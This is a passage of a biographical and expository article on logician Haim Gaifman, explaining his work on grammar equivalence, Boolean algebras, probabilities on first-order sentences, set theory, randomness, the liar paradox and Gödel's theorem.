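# Haim Gaifman: his career and his work in logic, probability and philosophy

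## Studies in Jerusalem and Berkeley, and the first results (to 1964)

Haim Gaifman (born 1934) is a logician who has also worked on grammar, probability and the philosophy of language. He was professor of mathematics at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and later professor of philosophy at Columbia University. Much of the interest in his work outside mathematics goes back to a 1964 paper in which he assigned probabilities to all the sentences of a logical language, including those that begin "for all" or "there exists".

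Logicians, philosophers and some AI researchers still cite this early work. In *Probabilities on Finite Models* (1976), Fagin proved, using a theory that Gaifman had introduced, that every sentence of a standard logical language is true either in almost all large finite structures or in almost none. Hutter, Ng and colleagues built on Gaifman's framework in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), where they looked for probabilities that a reasoning program could start from and then improve by learning. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel start from the same framework in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) to ask whether a computer could calculate probabilities for hypotheses as rich as those of science.

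### Education

Gaifman studied mathematics, philosophy and physics as an undergraduate. Columbia University's profile, *Haim Gaifman*, dates his M.Sc. from the Hebrew University to 1958. In *Formal Philosophy*, a volume of interviews, Gaifman recalled that he then planned a thesis on the foundations of probability. Its sponsor was Abraham Robinson, the logician who founded non-standard analysis. At the same time Gaifman was research assistant to Rudolf Carnap, the philosopher who had tried to make inductive reasoning a branch of logic.

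He never wrote that thesis. Instead, he took his doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1962, under Alfred Tarski, one of the century's leading logicians. His dissertation was in pure mathematics and, by his own account, was not strictly mathematical logic. He remained interested in probability, and in 1960 he presented an abstract on "probability models" at an international congress.

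### Two kinds of grammar

Gaifman was still a student when he obtained his first result, which answered a question from linguistics. In the early 1950s the prospect of machine translation led logicians and linguists to look for mechanical ways to find the structure of a sentence. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, of the Hebrew University, adapted the Polish logician Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz's idea of giving every word a category that fixes what it combines with, then checking by a kind of cancellation whether the whole string forms a sentence. Noam Chomsky, in the United States, instead used rules that generate sentences. Bar-Hillel (1962) defined both kinds of grammar in *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation*.

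A context-free grammar consists of a vocabulary of words, some auxiliary symbols (among them S, for "sentence") and finitely many rules. Each rule replaces one auxiliary symbol by a string of words and symbols, whatever stands to its left or right. A tiny example has these rules:

- S → NP VP
- VP → V NP
- NP → Ruth
- NP → Miriam
- V → sees

The derivation of "Ruth sees Miriam" is then S ⇒ NP VP ⇒ Ruth VP ⇒ Ruth V NP ⇒ Ruth sees NP ⇒ Ruth sees Miriam.

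In a categorial grammar the dictionary carries all the information about the particular language. There are a few basic categories, here *n* for names and *s* for sentences. From any two categories α and β one can build [α/β], the category of an expression that yields an α when a β follows it, and [β\α], the category of an expression that yields an α when a β comes before it. "Ruth" and "Miriam" get *n*. The verb "sees" gets [[n\s]/n], since it needs a name on its right and then a name on its left. The derivation cancels step by step:

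n, [[n\s]/n], n ⇒ n, [n\s] ⇒ s

Bar-Hillel conjectured that the two kinds of grammar define exactly the same languages. It is easy to show that every categorial grammar has an equivalent context-free grammar. Any cancellation, read backwards, is a context-free rule (the last step above becomes s → n [n\s]), and only finitely many categories can occur, because cancelling only takes apart the categories already in the dictionary. The converse is harder to show, because a context-free grammar can contain rules like S → NP VP that mention no words, and a categorial grammar has to express their effect through the categories of single words.

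Gaifman proved the conjecture in 1959, by a method that Bar-Hillel thought too complex to describe in a lecture. The proof includes a procedure for converting one grammar into the other. It also goes further than Bar-Hillel had asked, showing that categories that combine in only one direction are enough and never need more than two arguments. In the example, "sees" can be given a new basic category *v*, and "Miriam", as an object, the category [v\[n\s]]. The string n, v, [v\[n\s]] again cancels to s, but now the object operates on the verb. The two grammars have the same sentences but may give them different structures, so linguists call the equivalence *weak*.

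Bar-Hillel, Gaifman and Eli Shamir published the result in 1960 as "On Categorial and Phrase-Structure Grammars", which Philosophie.ch lists under the name *C. Gaifman*. Gaifman then compared context-free grammars with dependency grammars, which link each word directly to the word that governs it. In *On the Equivalence of Models of Language*, Gross (1962) independently proved that dependency grammars also define exactly the context-free languages. Gross credited Gaifman with the stronger result that dependency grammars can assign only some of the sentence structures that context-free grammars can.

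The equivalence was only partly good news for linguistics. Bar-Hillel already thought it "almost, but not quite, certain" that context-free grammars cannot describe natural languages adequately, and Gaifman's theorem implies that neither kind of grammar can generate a set of word strings that the other cannot.

### Boolean algebras under Tarski

The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Gaifman's dissertation as "Two Contributions to the Theory of Boolean Algebras". A Boolean algebra is a system of elements combined by operations that behave like "and", "or" and "not". The subsets of any set form one under intersection, union and complement. So do the sentences of a logical language, if equivalent sentences count as one element.

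Gaifman published part of his dissertation in *Concerning Measures on Boolean Algebras* (1964). A measure here is a function that gives the largest element the value 1 and adds up over disjoint elements, much as a probability does. It is *strictly positive* if only the zero element gets the value 0, which in terms of probability means that everything possible has a positive probability. An algebra with a strictly positive measure can contain only countably many disjoint elements at a time (the "countable chain condition"), because at most *n* disjoint elements can each have measure 1/n or more. In the 1930s Tarski asked whether every algebra that meets this condition has a strictly positive measure. In 1948 Alfred Horn and Tarski asked the same about a stronger condition, that one can sort the elements into classes B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, with at most *n* disjoint elements in Bₙ. Gaifman showed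 that neither condition is sufficient.

His counterexample starts with one generator b(x) for each real number x between 0 and 1, with no relations among them. Gaifman lists the intervals with rational endpoints as T₂, T₃ and so on, and chooses i² disjoint smaller intervals inside each Tᵢ. He then sets to zero any "and"-combination of i generators whose points lie in i different pieces of Tᵢ. If the resulting algebra had a strictly positive measure, every b(x) would have positive measure, so for some fixed n the points x whose generator has measure at least 1/n would be dense in some interval. That interval would contain Tᵢ for arbitrarily large i, and each of the i² pieces of such a Tᵢ would contain one of these points. Take one point from each piece. No i of these generators have a nonzero "and"-combination, so their measures would add up to less than i and average less than 1/i, which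 contradicts the lower bound of 1/n once i exceeds n. The longer part of the proof is checking that the algebra still meets Horn and Tarski's condition.

*Infinite Boolean polynomials I* (Gaifman 1964), another paper of that year, concerned complete Boolean algebras, in which "and" and "or" can combine infinitely many elements at once. Hales (1962), in *On the Nonexistence of Free Complete Boolean Algebras*, traced the problem to Rieger, who asked in 1951 whether there is a free algebra of this kind on countably many generators, one that satisfies only the equations that hold in all such algebras. Gaifman and Hales independently found that there is none, because countably many generators can produce arbitrarily large complete Boolean algebras, and a free one would have to be at least as large as every one of them.

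### Probabilities on sentences

In *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964), Gaifman returned to the subject of the thesis he had not written. The 18-page paper starts from Carnap's inductive logic.

Carnap had set up the programme of defining probabilities on formal sentences, but his languages could express little. As Gaifman and Snir describe them in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982), they had a countable list of names, finitely many one-place predicates such as "is red", and no quantifiers. In such a language one can write "toss 5 lands heads" and any finite combination of similar sentences, but not "some toss lands heads", a general law, or "a is heavier than b".

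Carnap's probabilities were also symmetric, meaning that swapping the names around leaves every probability unchanged. After a thousand tosses, the probability of heads on the next one can therefore depend only on how many heads there have been, not on their order. A reasoner who has watched heads and tails alternate for a thousand tosses must give heads the same probability on the next toss as if the same totals had come in a jumbled order.

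Gaifman moved to a full first-order language, that is, a formal language with names, predicates, "and", "or", "not", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" over objects. A model is a structure that gives the symbols of such a language a meaning, so that each sentence is true or false in it. Gaifman fixed a set of objects with a name for each and replaced the two values "true" and "false" by numbers from 0 to 1. He called the result a measure-model; an ordinary model is the special case in which only 0 and 1 occur. In the later formulation of Gaifman and Snir, the assignment Pr has to obey four rules:

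1. Equivalent sentences have the same probability.
2. A valid sentence has probability 1.
3. If A and B exclude each other, Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B).
4. Pr(∃x F(x)) = sup Pr(F(a₁) ∨ … ∨ F(aₙ)), where the supremum runs over all finite lists of names.

The first three rules only make Pr a measure on the Boolean algebra of sentences. Rule 4, the Gaifman condition, connects the quantifiers to the objects. The supremum is the smallest number that none of the listed probabilities exceeds. So the probability that *something* is F is the value that the probability of "a is F, or b is F, or c is F …" approaches as one adds more names.

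Take a fair coin, tossed without end, and let H(k) mean that toss k lands heads. The chance that the first n tosses are all tails is 2^(−n), and therefore

Pr(H(1) ∨ … ∨ H(n)) = 1 − 2^(−n).

The values are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with 1023/1024 at ten tosses. Their supremum is 1, so by rule 4 the sentence "some toss is heads" has probability 1, and its negation, "every toss is tails", has probability 0.

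The same method works for sentences with several quantifiers, such as "after every toss there is a later toss that lands heads". By the calculation just given, a later head has probability 1 whichever toss one starts from. Any finite number of these claims therefore hold together with probability 1. Since the condition makes the probability of a "for all" sentence the limit of the probabilities of finite conjunctions, the whole sentence also has probability 1. In general, as Gaifman and Snir prove for their setting, the probabilities of sentences without quantifiers determine those of all other sentences, so specifying how likely the finite patterns are is enough to define a probability over the entire language.

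Rule 4 does not follow from rules 1 to 3, even when every object has a name. Suppose a reasoner is certain that some toss lands heads but also certain, of each particular toss, that it lands tails. Any finite selection of these opinions is true together in a world where the first head comes late enough, so they satisfy rules 1 to 3, and only rule 4 excludes them. Mercier and colleagues call rule 4 natural when every object has a name, and argue that in that case it follows from the other rules. Their argument has a gap because it uses a lemma that Gaifman and Snir proved by assuming rule 4.

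A prior is the probability function a reasoner starts from, before any evidence. The fair-coin prior in the coin example is dogmatic about "every toss is tails" because no run of tails, however long, will raise that sentence's probability above 0, even though the sentence is consistent. This is a fault of the prior, not of the condition. If the reasoner instead allows one chance in a thousand that the coin has tails on both sides, the probability of "every toss is tails" starts at 0.001, rises to about 0.51 after ten tails in a row, and passes 0.999 after twenty.

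This open-mindedness still has a limit. Hutter and colleagues point out that no probability can both meet the Gaifman condition and give a positive value to every consistent sentence, because some consistent sentences are true only in worlds containing things that have no name, and the condition gives those sentences probability 0. They also show that a probability can meet the condition and give a positive value to every sentence that can be true without such things, and that this allows a reasoner to learn general laws in the limit. This is a considerable gain for a programme that Carnap had begun without quantifiers.

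The condition has strong consequences in arithmetic, where every natural number has a name. Suppose a probability gives 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers with addition and multiplication. Suppose also that each instance of "n has property F" can be verified by calculation, but the general statement has no proof from these axioms. Each instance gets probability 1, so by the condition "every number has F" does too. Mercier and colleagues extend this argument to all levels of quantifiers, showing that a probability that gives 1 to the theorems of Peano arithmetic and obeys the condition must give 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every falsehood. By Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth, no formula of arithmetic defines such a function, so no computer program can compute it. The condition therefore suits a reasoner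 who knows every truth of arithmetic but may be uncertain about empirical matters, such as coin tosses or the color of ravens. Gaifman returned to reasoners with less knowledge in a 2004 paper.

Although Gaifman had dropped symmetry as a general requirement, he studied it as a special case. Ackerman, Freer and Patel (2017), in *Countable infinitary theories admitting an invariant measure*, report that he found a symmetric measure-model for every countable first-order theory, but that for some theories he had to let different names stand for the same object. To see why, suppose a theory implies that exactly one thing is F, and infinitely many names all denote different things. By symmetry, each name has the same probability of denoting the F. Infinitely many mutually exclusive events can have the same probability only if that probability is 0, so "something is F" also has probability 0, which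 contradicts the theory.

Gaifman wrote that characterizing the theories that avoid this problem "seems to be difficult", and the question stayed open for 53 years, until Ackerman and colleagues answered it for countable languages and domains. They showed that a theory has a symmetric measure-model with distinct objects for distinct names exactly when it has a completion in which no formula singles out a further object from objects already given. The theory of dense orderings without endpoints meets this condition, because there are always many points between any two given points, and no formula singles out one of them.

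Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended the framework in "Assigning Probabilities to Logical Formulas" (1966) and named the condition after Gaifman. They used an infinitary language, in which "and" and "or" can join countably many sentences. "Toss 1 is heads, or toss 2 is heads, or …" is then a single sentence, and its probability is the supremum in Gaifman's rule. The language can also express more of ordinary probability theory. For example, no first-order sentence with H as its only predicate expresses that the proportion of heads tends to one half. An infinitary sentence can express this by saying that for every k there is an N such that, for every n ≥ N, the proportion of heads in the first n tosses is within 1/k of one half. The quantifiers over k, N and n abbreviate infinite conjunctions and disjunctions, and each claim about n tosses is a finite combination of H(1) to H(n). For the fair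 coin, this sentence has probability 1.

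## Professor of mathematics at the Hebrew University: set theory, arithmetic and the work with Marc Snir

Gaifman spent most of his academic career in the mathematics department of the Hebrew University, where he was a professor. He also held the Eleanor Roosevelt chair in History and Philosophy of Science. According to Columbia University's profile, he taught philosophy courses while he was a professor there and directed the programme in History and Philosophy of Science. Gaifman recalled that he wrote on philosophical subjects only occasionally in these years, though he held visiting posts in philosophy and computer science. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists two of his doctoral students at the Hebrew University, Shlomo Vinner (1971) and Leo Marcus (1975), and one at Tel Aviv University, Arnon Avron (1985).

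### Iterated ultrapowers

Most of Gaifman's work in mathematical logic was in set theory, where, according to his website, he invented the technique of iterated ultrapowers. An ultrapower is a new model built from an old one. The kind used here requires a measurable cardinal, an uncountable size κ so big that the subsets of a set of that size can be sorted into "large" and "small" so that exactly one of each subset and its complement is large, every set with just one element is small, and any collection of fewer than κ large sets has a large intersection. The usual axioms of set theory do not prove that such a cardinal exists.

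The ultrapower is a new model whose objects are represented by the functions f that assign a set f(i) to each i below κ. Two functions f and g stand for the same object if f(i) = g(i) for a large set of i, and f counts as a member of g if f(i) ∈ g(i) for a large set of i. By a theorem of Jerzy Łoś, a first-order statement holds of objects in the new model exactly when it holds of their values for a large set of i. The constant functions therefore form a copy of the old universe inside the new model, and the same sentences are true in both. The construction leaves everything below κ in place but moves κ itself upwards, because the function f(i) = i stands for an ordinal (a position in a transfinite count) outside this copy that comes after every ordinal below κ and before the copy of κ.

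The new model, M₁, has its own measurable cardinal, the copy of κ, so one can build an ultrapower inside M₁ to get M₂, another inside M₂ to get M₃, and so on. Gaifman's idea was to continue past the finite stages to a limit model, M_ω. Each object of M_ω is an object of some Mₙ, identified with all its copies in the later models. M_ω again satisfies the same sentences, so the construction can continue from there through all the ordinals. Gaifman proved that the membership relation never acquires an infinite descending chain, x₁ ∋ x₂ ∋ x₃ and so on, at a limit. Ordinary sets never have such a chain, and ruling it out ensures that every stage is again a model made of ordinary sets.

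He applied iterated ultrapowers to Kurt Gödel's constructible sets, which are built in stages indexed by the ordinals, starting from nothing and adding at each stage only the sets that some formula defines over what is already there. Dana Scott had used a single ultrapower to show that, if a measurable cardinal exists, some sets are not constructible. Iterated ultrapowers show that, under the same assumption, only countably many of the uncountably many sets of natural numbers are constructible. In its modern form, the argument starts with a countable model that mirrors the universe of sets and repeats the ultrapower ω₁ times, where ω₁ is the first uncountable ordinal. No step adds a set of natural numbers, because these lie far below the measurable cardinal. But every step pushes the measurable cardinal up, and after ω₁ steps the model is tall enough to contain all the constructible sets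 of natural numbers. The original countable model must therefore have contained them already, so there are only countably many. Kenneth Kunen and others later made the technique a standard tool for comparing models of set theory.

### Models of arithmetic and the locality theorem

Gaifman used a similar construction in arithmetic. Peano arithmetic has non-standard models, which contain infinite numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Robert MacDowell and Ernst Specker had shown that one can extend any model of Peano arithmetic with new numbers larger than all the old ones, without changing the truth of any statement about the old numbers. Gaifman studied the types, or complete descriptions, that such a new number can satisfy. He found types so specific that adding one number of that type gives a minimal extension, with no model strictly between the old one and the new one. He could also add many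 such numbers at once, arranged in any linear order. The symmetries of the extended model that fix the old numbers then match the symmetries of that order. For example, if the added numbers are ordered like the integers, one such symmetry shifts each of them to the next, but if they are ordered like 1, 2, 3 and so on, the only such symmetry is the one that moves nothing.

His locality theorem of 1982 limits what first-order sentences can express. Two objects are neighbours if some basic relation connects them, and the distance between two objects is the smallest number of steps from neighbour to neighbour. Gaifman proved that every first-order sentence is equivalent to a combination, by "and", "or" and "not", of sentences of the form "there are s objects, all more than 2r steps apart, and the surroundings of each within r steps meet a given first-order condition". It follows that no first-order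 sentence about vertices and edges expresses that a graph is connected. For example, a single ring of 2n vertices is connected, and two separate rings of n vertices each are not. If n is large enough for the values of s and r in a given combination, the surroundings of every vertex are the same short path in both graphs, and both have room for s such vertices far apart. The sentence is therefore true in both graphs or false in both.

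### The 1982 paper with Snir: learning from evidence

Gaifman returned to probabilities on sentences with Marc Snir, a computer scientist who was also at the Hebrew University and later worked on parallel computing. Gaifman's 1964 framework allowed any first-order language, but a language whose only predicate is "toss n lands heads" can express few interesting hypotheses about the tosses. Gaifman and Snir therefore took the language of arithmetic, with a name for every natural number, and added finitely many empirical predicates, such as H(n) for "toss n lands heads". The numbers label tosses, ravens or moments. Possible worlds differ in which tosses land heads, but arithmetic is the same in all of them, so every true sentence of pure arithmetic has probability 1.

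This language can express "toss n lands heads exactly when n is prime" or "some computer program generates the whole sequence". Because single numbers can encode finite sequences of tosses, it can also express "the proportion of heads tends to one half", for which Scott and Krauss had needed infinitely long sentences. With suitable predicates, a world can even be a sequence of real numbers or the path of a particle.

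Their main theorem about learning concerns a reasoner who makes one observation after another and updates by conditional probability. The reasoner may choose each test in light of earlier results. If the tests eventually distinguish any two worlds, then with probability 1, the probability of every hypothesis in the language tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. Two reasoners whose priors are definable in arithmetic and rule out the same hypotheses will also, with probability 1, come to agree, in the sense that the largest difference between their probabilities, over all sentences of the language, shrinks to 0.

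Take a prior split evenly between "always heads" and a fair coin. Ten heads in a row are certain on the first hypothesis and have probability 1/1024 on the second, so after ten heads the probability of "always heads" is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 · 1/1024) = 1024/1025.

A pure fair-coin prior assigns "always heads" probability 0. After ten heads, it still gives heads on the next toss a probability of 1/2, while the even split gives it 2049/2050. The theorem does not guarantee that the two will agree, because only the fair-coin prior rules out "always heads".

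Gaifman and Snir did not claim that this justifies any particular prior. The theorem does not estimate how long agreement will take, and the "probability 1" in it comes from the reasoner's own prior. Someone who is certain that the coin is fair is also certain of learning the truth, and will be wrong about both if the coin has two heads. Gaifman and Snir called results like this one and the law of large numbers "inner answers".

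### Randomness

The theorem allows learning to fail in some worlds, provided that their total probability is 0. Gaifman and Snir connected these worlds with what makes a sequence random. Intuitively, a random sequence of tosses is a typical product of a fair coin, so it should have every property that such sequences have with probability 1. Taken literally, this excludes every sequence, because any particular sequence has probability 0, so being different from it is a property with probability 1 that the sequence itself lacks.

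Gaifman and Snir solved this by counting only the properties that sentences of a chosen class express. Because there are only countably many sentences, a sequence has all of these properties at once with probability 1. Larger classes usually give stricter notions of randomness. Per Martin-Löf and Claus-Peter Schnorr had each defined random sequences by the statistical tests they pass, and Gaifman and Snir showed that both definitions come from particular choices of sentences. Their own definition also covers other priors and worlds that are not sequences of tosses. If the prior and the testing procedure are definable in arithmetic, and the tests have limited complexity, the worlds that are random with respect to all sentences are exactly those in which the reasoner's probabilities converge to the truth about every hypothesis.

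Gaifman also showed that a single sentence can express that a sequence is random, in Martin-Löf's sense, for a coin with *some* fixed bias. A reasoner can therefore assign a probability to the hypothesis "these are independent tosses of one coin" and weigh it against a deterministic law.

### Putnam's argument and the price of an open mind

A reasoner whose prior rules out little can learn more. Hilary Putnam had argued that this limits any inductive logic a machine could carry out, an objection to Carnap's hope of defining, once and for all, how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Gaifman and Snir proved a stronger version of Putnam's result by the same method, a diagonal argument.

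Take any computable prior and build a sequence of tosses against it. Before each toss, calculate the probability of heads given the results so far. If it is above 1/2, let the toss land tails, and otherwise heads. No outcome in this sequence had a probability above 1/2 beforehand, so the first m outcomes together have a probability of at most (1/2)^m, and the law describing the whole sequence has probability 0. Yet a program can generate the sequence, simply by calculating with the prior. (A program cannot always tell whether a real number is exactly 1/2, so the full proof allows a small margin.)

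For the fair-coin prior, the probability of heads is always 1/2, and the construction yields "always heads", which this prior could not learn. The even split gives heads a probability of 3/4 on the first toss, so the sequence begins with tails. This refutes "always heads" and leaves only the fair coin, so every later toss lands heads. The even split therefore cannot learn "tails once, then always heads". If this law were added to the mixture, the construction would produce another law that the new mixture could not learn.

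Gaifman and Snir then studied how much harder a prior must be to define if it is to be less dogmatic. They graded priors by how hard it is to define the probabilities of finite combinations of observations. On the first level, a program can calculate these probabilities to any accuracy. On the second, a program can only make a series of guesses that converges to the right value, with no way to tell how close each guess is. Each further level allows one more alternation of "for all" and "there exists" in the definition.

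Within a level, one can always make a prior somewhat less dogmatic by mixing in a law that it had ruled out. But no prior on a level gives a positive probability to every hypothesis that the other priors on that level do. To construct a prior that does, one has to go up a level, list all the priors of the level below and mix them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The mixture is harder to define than the priors in it because one must first work out which of the candidate definitions really define a probability.

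No definable prior avoids dogmatism altogether, however complex its definition. One example is the hypothesis that toss n lands heads exactly when the nth sentence of arithmetic is true. If a definable prior gave this hypothesis a positive probability, arithmetical truth would be definable, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Every definable prior therefore gives the hypothesis probability 0, although it is consistent.

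The results are less discouraging for more modest purposes, since Gaifman and Snir could construct a computable prior that gives a positive probability to each law in any computable list of computable laws. Still, Gaifman later concluded that Bayesian methods must have a limit: "At some junctures we must jump to conclusions not via conditionalization." The theorems support this only in principle, because they sort priors into levels so coarse that every prior a computer can use is on the lowest one, whether it takes a second or a million years to calculate. Gaifman and Snir expected finer scales to be more interesting, and in 2005 Gaifman wrote that more realistic estimates of how much computation is needed were still to be worked out.

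### Later work on rich languages

Hutter and colleagues thought the ideas in the 1982 paper deserved more attention. In 2012 they extended non-dogmatic priors to higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as objects. They also showed that a prior must meet two conditions to learn every general law that could hold in a world where everything has a name. It must satisfy the Gaifman condition, and it must give a positive probability to every sentence that could be true in such a world.

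Hutter and colleagues gave the example of a prior that treats the color of each raven as an independent event, with probability 1/2 for black. It fails in the same way as the fair-coin prior, because no number of black ravens changes its prediction for the next one. They concluded that one has to consider general sentences when constructing a prior, even if one only wants to predict the next raven. They also showed how to extend degrees of belief in a few sentences to the whole language, where this can be done, while adding as little information as possible. They described how a reasoning agent might use such a prior, but called the agent fictitious because many of its steps are not computable, and they left the question of approximations open.

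Mercier and colleagues took up computability in June 2026. They started from two requirements in Putnam's work: the language should be rich enough for science, and the probabilities should be accessible, ideally by computation. They objected that Gaifman and Snir's grading covers only finite combinations of observations, which contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers. The objection is fair if one wants to use a prior. The graded values determine the probabilities of all other sentences, but Gaifman and Snir's own results show that calculating those probabilities can become harder with each alternation of quantifiers. A prior on the lowest level is therefore easy to specify, but the probability it gives a complicated hypothesis may be hard to calculate.

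Mercier and colleagues proposed replacing truth with provability. Their weaker rules require probability 1 only for the theorems of Peano arithmetic, and require the probabilities of two sentences to add up only when the axioms prove that the sentences exclude each other. They also dropped the Gaifman condition. Some priors that obey these rules are on the second level. One construction goes through all sentences in a fixed order and accepts each sentence unless its negation follows from the axioms and the sentences already accepted, in which case it accepts the negation. It gives every accepted sentence probability 1 and every other sentence probability 0. Observations cannot change the probabilities in such a prior, but they can change those in a mixture of several such priors built from different assumptions about the observations.

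No computable prior obeys even these weaker rules. If one did, a program could go through the sentences in order and, at each step, keep either the sentence or its negation, whichever it first found to have positive probability together with the earlier choices. At least one of the two always does, and a sufficiently accurate calculation will reveal it. The program would produce a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which is impossible by J. Barkley Rosser's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Mercier and colleagues considered the second-level priors unsatisfactory too, because one never knows during the calculation how far the current guess is from the true value. As a next step, they suggested dropping the requirement that every theorem have probability 1, and requiring only that a reasoner who has learned both A and "A implies B" be able to conclude B.

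## Philosophy at Columbia: self-reference, mathematics and rational choice

Gaifman had moved to Columbia University in New York by May 1992, and he gave it as his affiliation in *Pointers to Truth* (1992), his main paper on self-reference. In August 2026 Columbia still listed him as full-time faculty in its philosophy department. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists two doctoral students of his at Columbia, Simon Eades (1998) and Yang Liu (2015), who also wrote with him on decision theory. Gaifman and Anubav Vasudevan wrote "Deceptive Updating and Minimal Information Methods" (2012), a critique of a common rule for revising probabilities.

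### Pointers and the liar

Gaifman published a paper on paradoxes of self-reference in 1983, and he presented the basic ideas of *Pointers to Truth* in October 1985, at a conference in memory of Bar-Hillel. Its central puzzle has two lines. Line 1 reads "The sentence on line 1 is not true", and line 2 repeats it word for word. If the sentence on line 1 were true, it would not be true, because that is what it states. So it is not true. But writing down this conclusion produces line 2, which is the same sentence that was just found not to be true.

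One can deal with the simpler liar paradox, "This sentence is false", by allowing sentences that are neither true nor false. That does not help here, because a sentence that is neither is still not true, and the problem is how to say so truly. Yet the difficulty hardly arises in conversation. If Jack says that what he is saying at this moment is nonsense, and Jill agrees, most people will think that only Jill has a point.

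Gaifman therefore gave truth values to particular utterances and inscriptions, so that two copies of one sentence can have different values. He called anything that points to a sentence a *pointer*, and assigned truth values to pointers. An inscription points to the sentence it displays, but a pointer can also point to a sentence that nobody has written down, such as the negation of the sentence on line 5.

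The value of a pointer depends on its sentence and also on the other pointers that one has to evaluate first. A pointer to "p is true" depends on p, and a pointer to "not A" depends on a pointer to A. There are three values, true, false and GAP, where GAP marks a recognised failure to be either of the other two. Gaifman's procedure has three groups of rules:

- **Standard rules.** Ordinary sentences get their values in the usual way, and "not", "or" and the quantifiers work as usual. If p is true or false, "p is true" has the same value as p, and "p is false" has the opposite value.
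- **Gap rules.** Suppose some pointers without values all depend on one another, directly or through others in the group, and on no other pointer that still lacks a value. If no rule makes any of them true or false, they all get GAP together. A single pointer also gets GAP if everything it depends on has a value and still no rule makes it true or false.
- **Jump rules.** Once p has GAP, any pointer to "p is true" or "p is false" that has no value yet becomes false.

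To apply the rules to the puzzle, call the two inscriptions 1 and 2. Each denies the shorter sentence "The sentence on line 1 is true". Call the pointers to that sentence 1a and 2a.

1. Inscription 1 depends on 1a, and 1a depends on 1. Neither depends on anything else, so they form a closed loop, and both get GAP.
2. Inscription 2 depends on 2a, and 2a depends on 1. Since 1 now has GAP and 2a has no value yet, a jump rule makes 2a false.
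3. Inscription 2 is the negation of 2a, so it is true.

The procedure also handles loops that arise by accident. Suppose Jill says that what Jack says is true, while Jack says that either a certain mathematical conjecture is true or what Jill says is false. If the conjecture is true, both statements are true. If it is false, the statements form a loop and both get GAP, and a third person who says that Jill's statement is not true will be right. Gaifman reports that the order of applying the rules never affects the result, and that two pointers to the same sentence can differ in value only if one of them gets GAP.

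Saul Kripke's theory of truth (1975) corresponds to the standard rules alone and leaves both lines of the puzzle without a value. Kripke suggested that the judgement "the liar sentence is not true" belongs to a later stage in the development of language. Gaifman objected that Jack and Jill need no new language. His own system has levels, like Tarski's hierarchy of languages, but the evaluation determines them. A pointer's level is roughly the number of nested jumps its evaluation requires, so inscription 1 is on level 0 and inscription 2 on level 1.

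Tyler Burge proposed in 1979 that the word "true" shifts its reference with the context, as "I" does from speaker to speaker. Gaifman tested this by replacing "true" on line 1 with a new word, "true\*", that permanently means whatever "true" means there. By the same reasoning as before, the new sentence is not true\*, and writing this on line 2 repeats the new sentence. The puzzle remains even though no word has changed its meaning. With "I am tall", by contrast, replacing "I" with the speaker's name removes the dependence on who is speaking. Gaifman concluded that the meanings of a sentence's words do not always settle whether an utterance of it is true, because the utterance's place among other utterances can also matter.

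In a theory with a third truth value, a sentence can be about that value. If line 1 reads "The sentence on line 1 is either false or a gap", it forms a loop and gets GAP. But then it is a gap, as it states, so it seems that it should be true. On Gaifman's account, the inscription on line 1 fails to state anything, but a second copy of the same words successfully states that the sentence on line 1 is either false or a gap. This requires no new rule, because "p is a gap" just means that p is neither true nor false, and the jump rules cover both parts. However, he has to restrict the natural principle that if x is not true, then the sentence "x is not true" is true, keeping it only for pointers that have not themselves failed.

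This answer works only if another pointer is always available. Gaifman's theorem guarantees one for every gap, provided that each pointer depends on only finitely many others and each sentence has enough independent pointers. The theorem covers any conversation in which finitely many people make finitely many statements. Languages that can describe pointing are harder to handle. Such a language can contain a sentence meaning "no pointer to this sentence is true." All its pointers depend on one another and fail together, so reporting the failure requires a different sentence rather than a new copy.

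Gaifman acknowledged that in some very expressive languages his basic procedure leaves "holes", gaps that no pointer can truly describe as gaps. More elaborate versions of the procedure remove some of them. He thought it highly plausible that rich languages must have holes, but he had no proof. He wanted to push the paradoxes of truth to the edges of the subject, where few people meet them, as axiomatic set theory had done with the paradoxes of sets.

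### Gödel's theorem and machines

*What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show* (2000) also centres on self-reference. John Lucas, Roger Penrose and, in 1999, Storrs McCall had used Gödel's theorem to argue that human reasoning cannot be the work of a computer. Gaifman thought the argument fails but that something interesting remains.

Let T be a formal system that is strong enough for some elementary arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. Gödel constructed a sentence G that states, in a numerical code, that T has no proof of G. If T did prove G, it could also prove that such a proof exists, because checking a proof is only a calculation. T would then contradict itself. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. This argument is simple enough to carry out inside T. So if T could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which no consistent T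 can do.

The most direct form of the argument against computers is that any theorem-proving program works in some such system T, and so cannot prove that T is consistent, whereas mathematicians seem to know that it is. They can reason that the axioms of T are true and that its rules lead only from truths to truths. Some philosophers have concluded from this that people grasp truth while computers merely manipulate symbols. Gaifman replied that a program can reason in the same way if it works in a richer system that defines truth for the language of T.

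Self-reflection seems a better candidate for a human advantage, but it depends on a mathematician recognising that a system represents her reasoning. If she realises that T does so, she will accept that T is consistent, add this as a new axiom, and then do the same with the stronger system, so no single system seems to capture everything she can do. Gaifman pointed out that there may be a system, T\*, that yields exactly what human mathematicians can prove but is too complicated for any of them to recognise as valid. They might come to believe that T\* is consistent because its results had always been correct, or because some superior being had vouched for it, but neither would be a mathematical reason. Working together would not help them either, since one large program could simulate a whole community of mathematicians.

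Gödel's theorem therefore leaves open whether mathematicians are machines. It implies that, if they are, they cannot fully understand their own program. If they did, they would see that it is consistent and so prove something that the program cannot. Better memories or longer lives would not remove this limit. Gaifman compared the situation to Spinoza's view that people feel free because they do not know what determines their actions. In *On Ontology and Realism in Mathematics* (2012), he found it more plausible that some unknown algorithm constrains the brain than that mathematicians could, in principle, reach every mathematical truth by continually adding axioms.

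### Realism without objects

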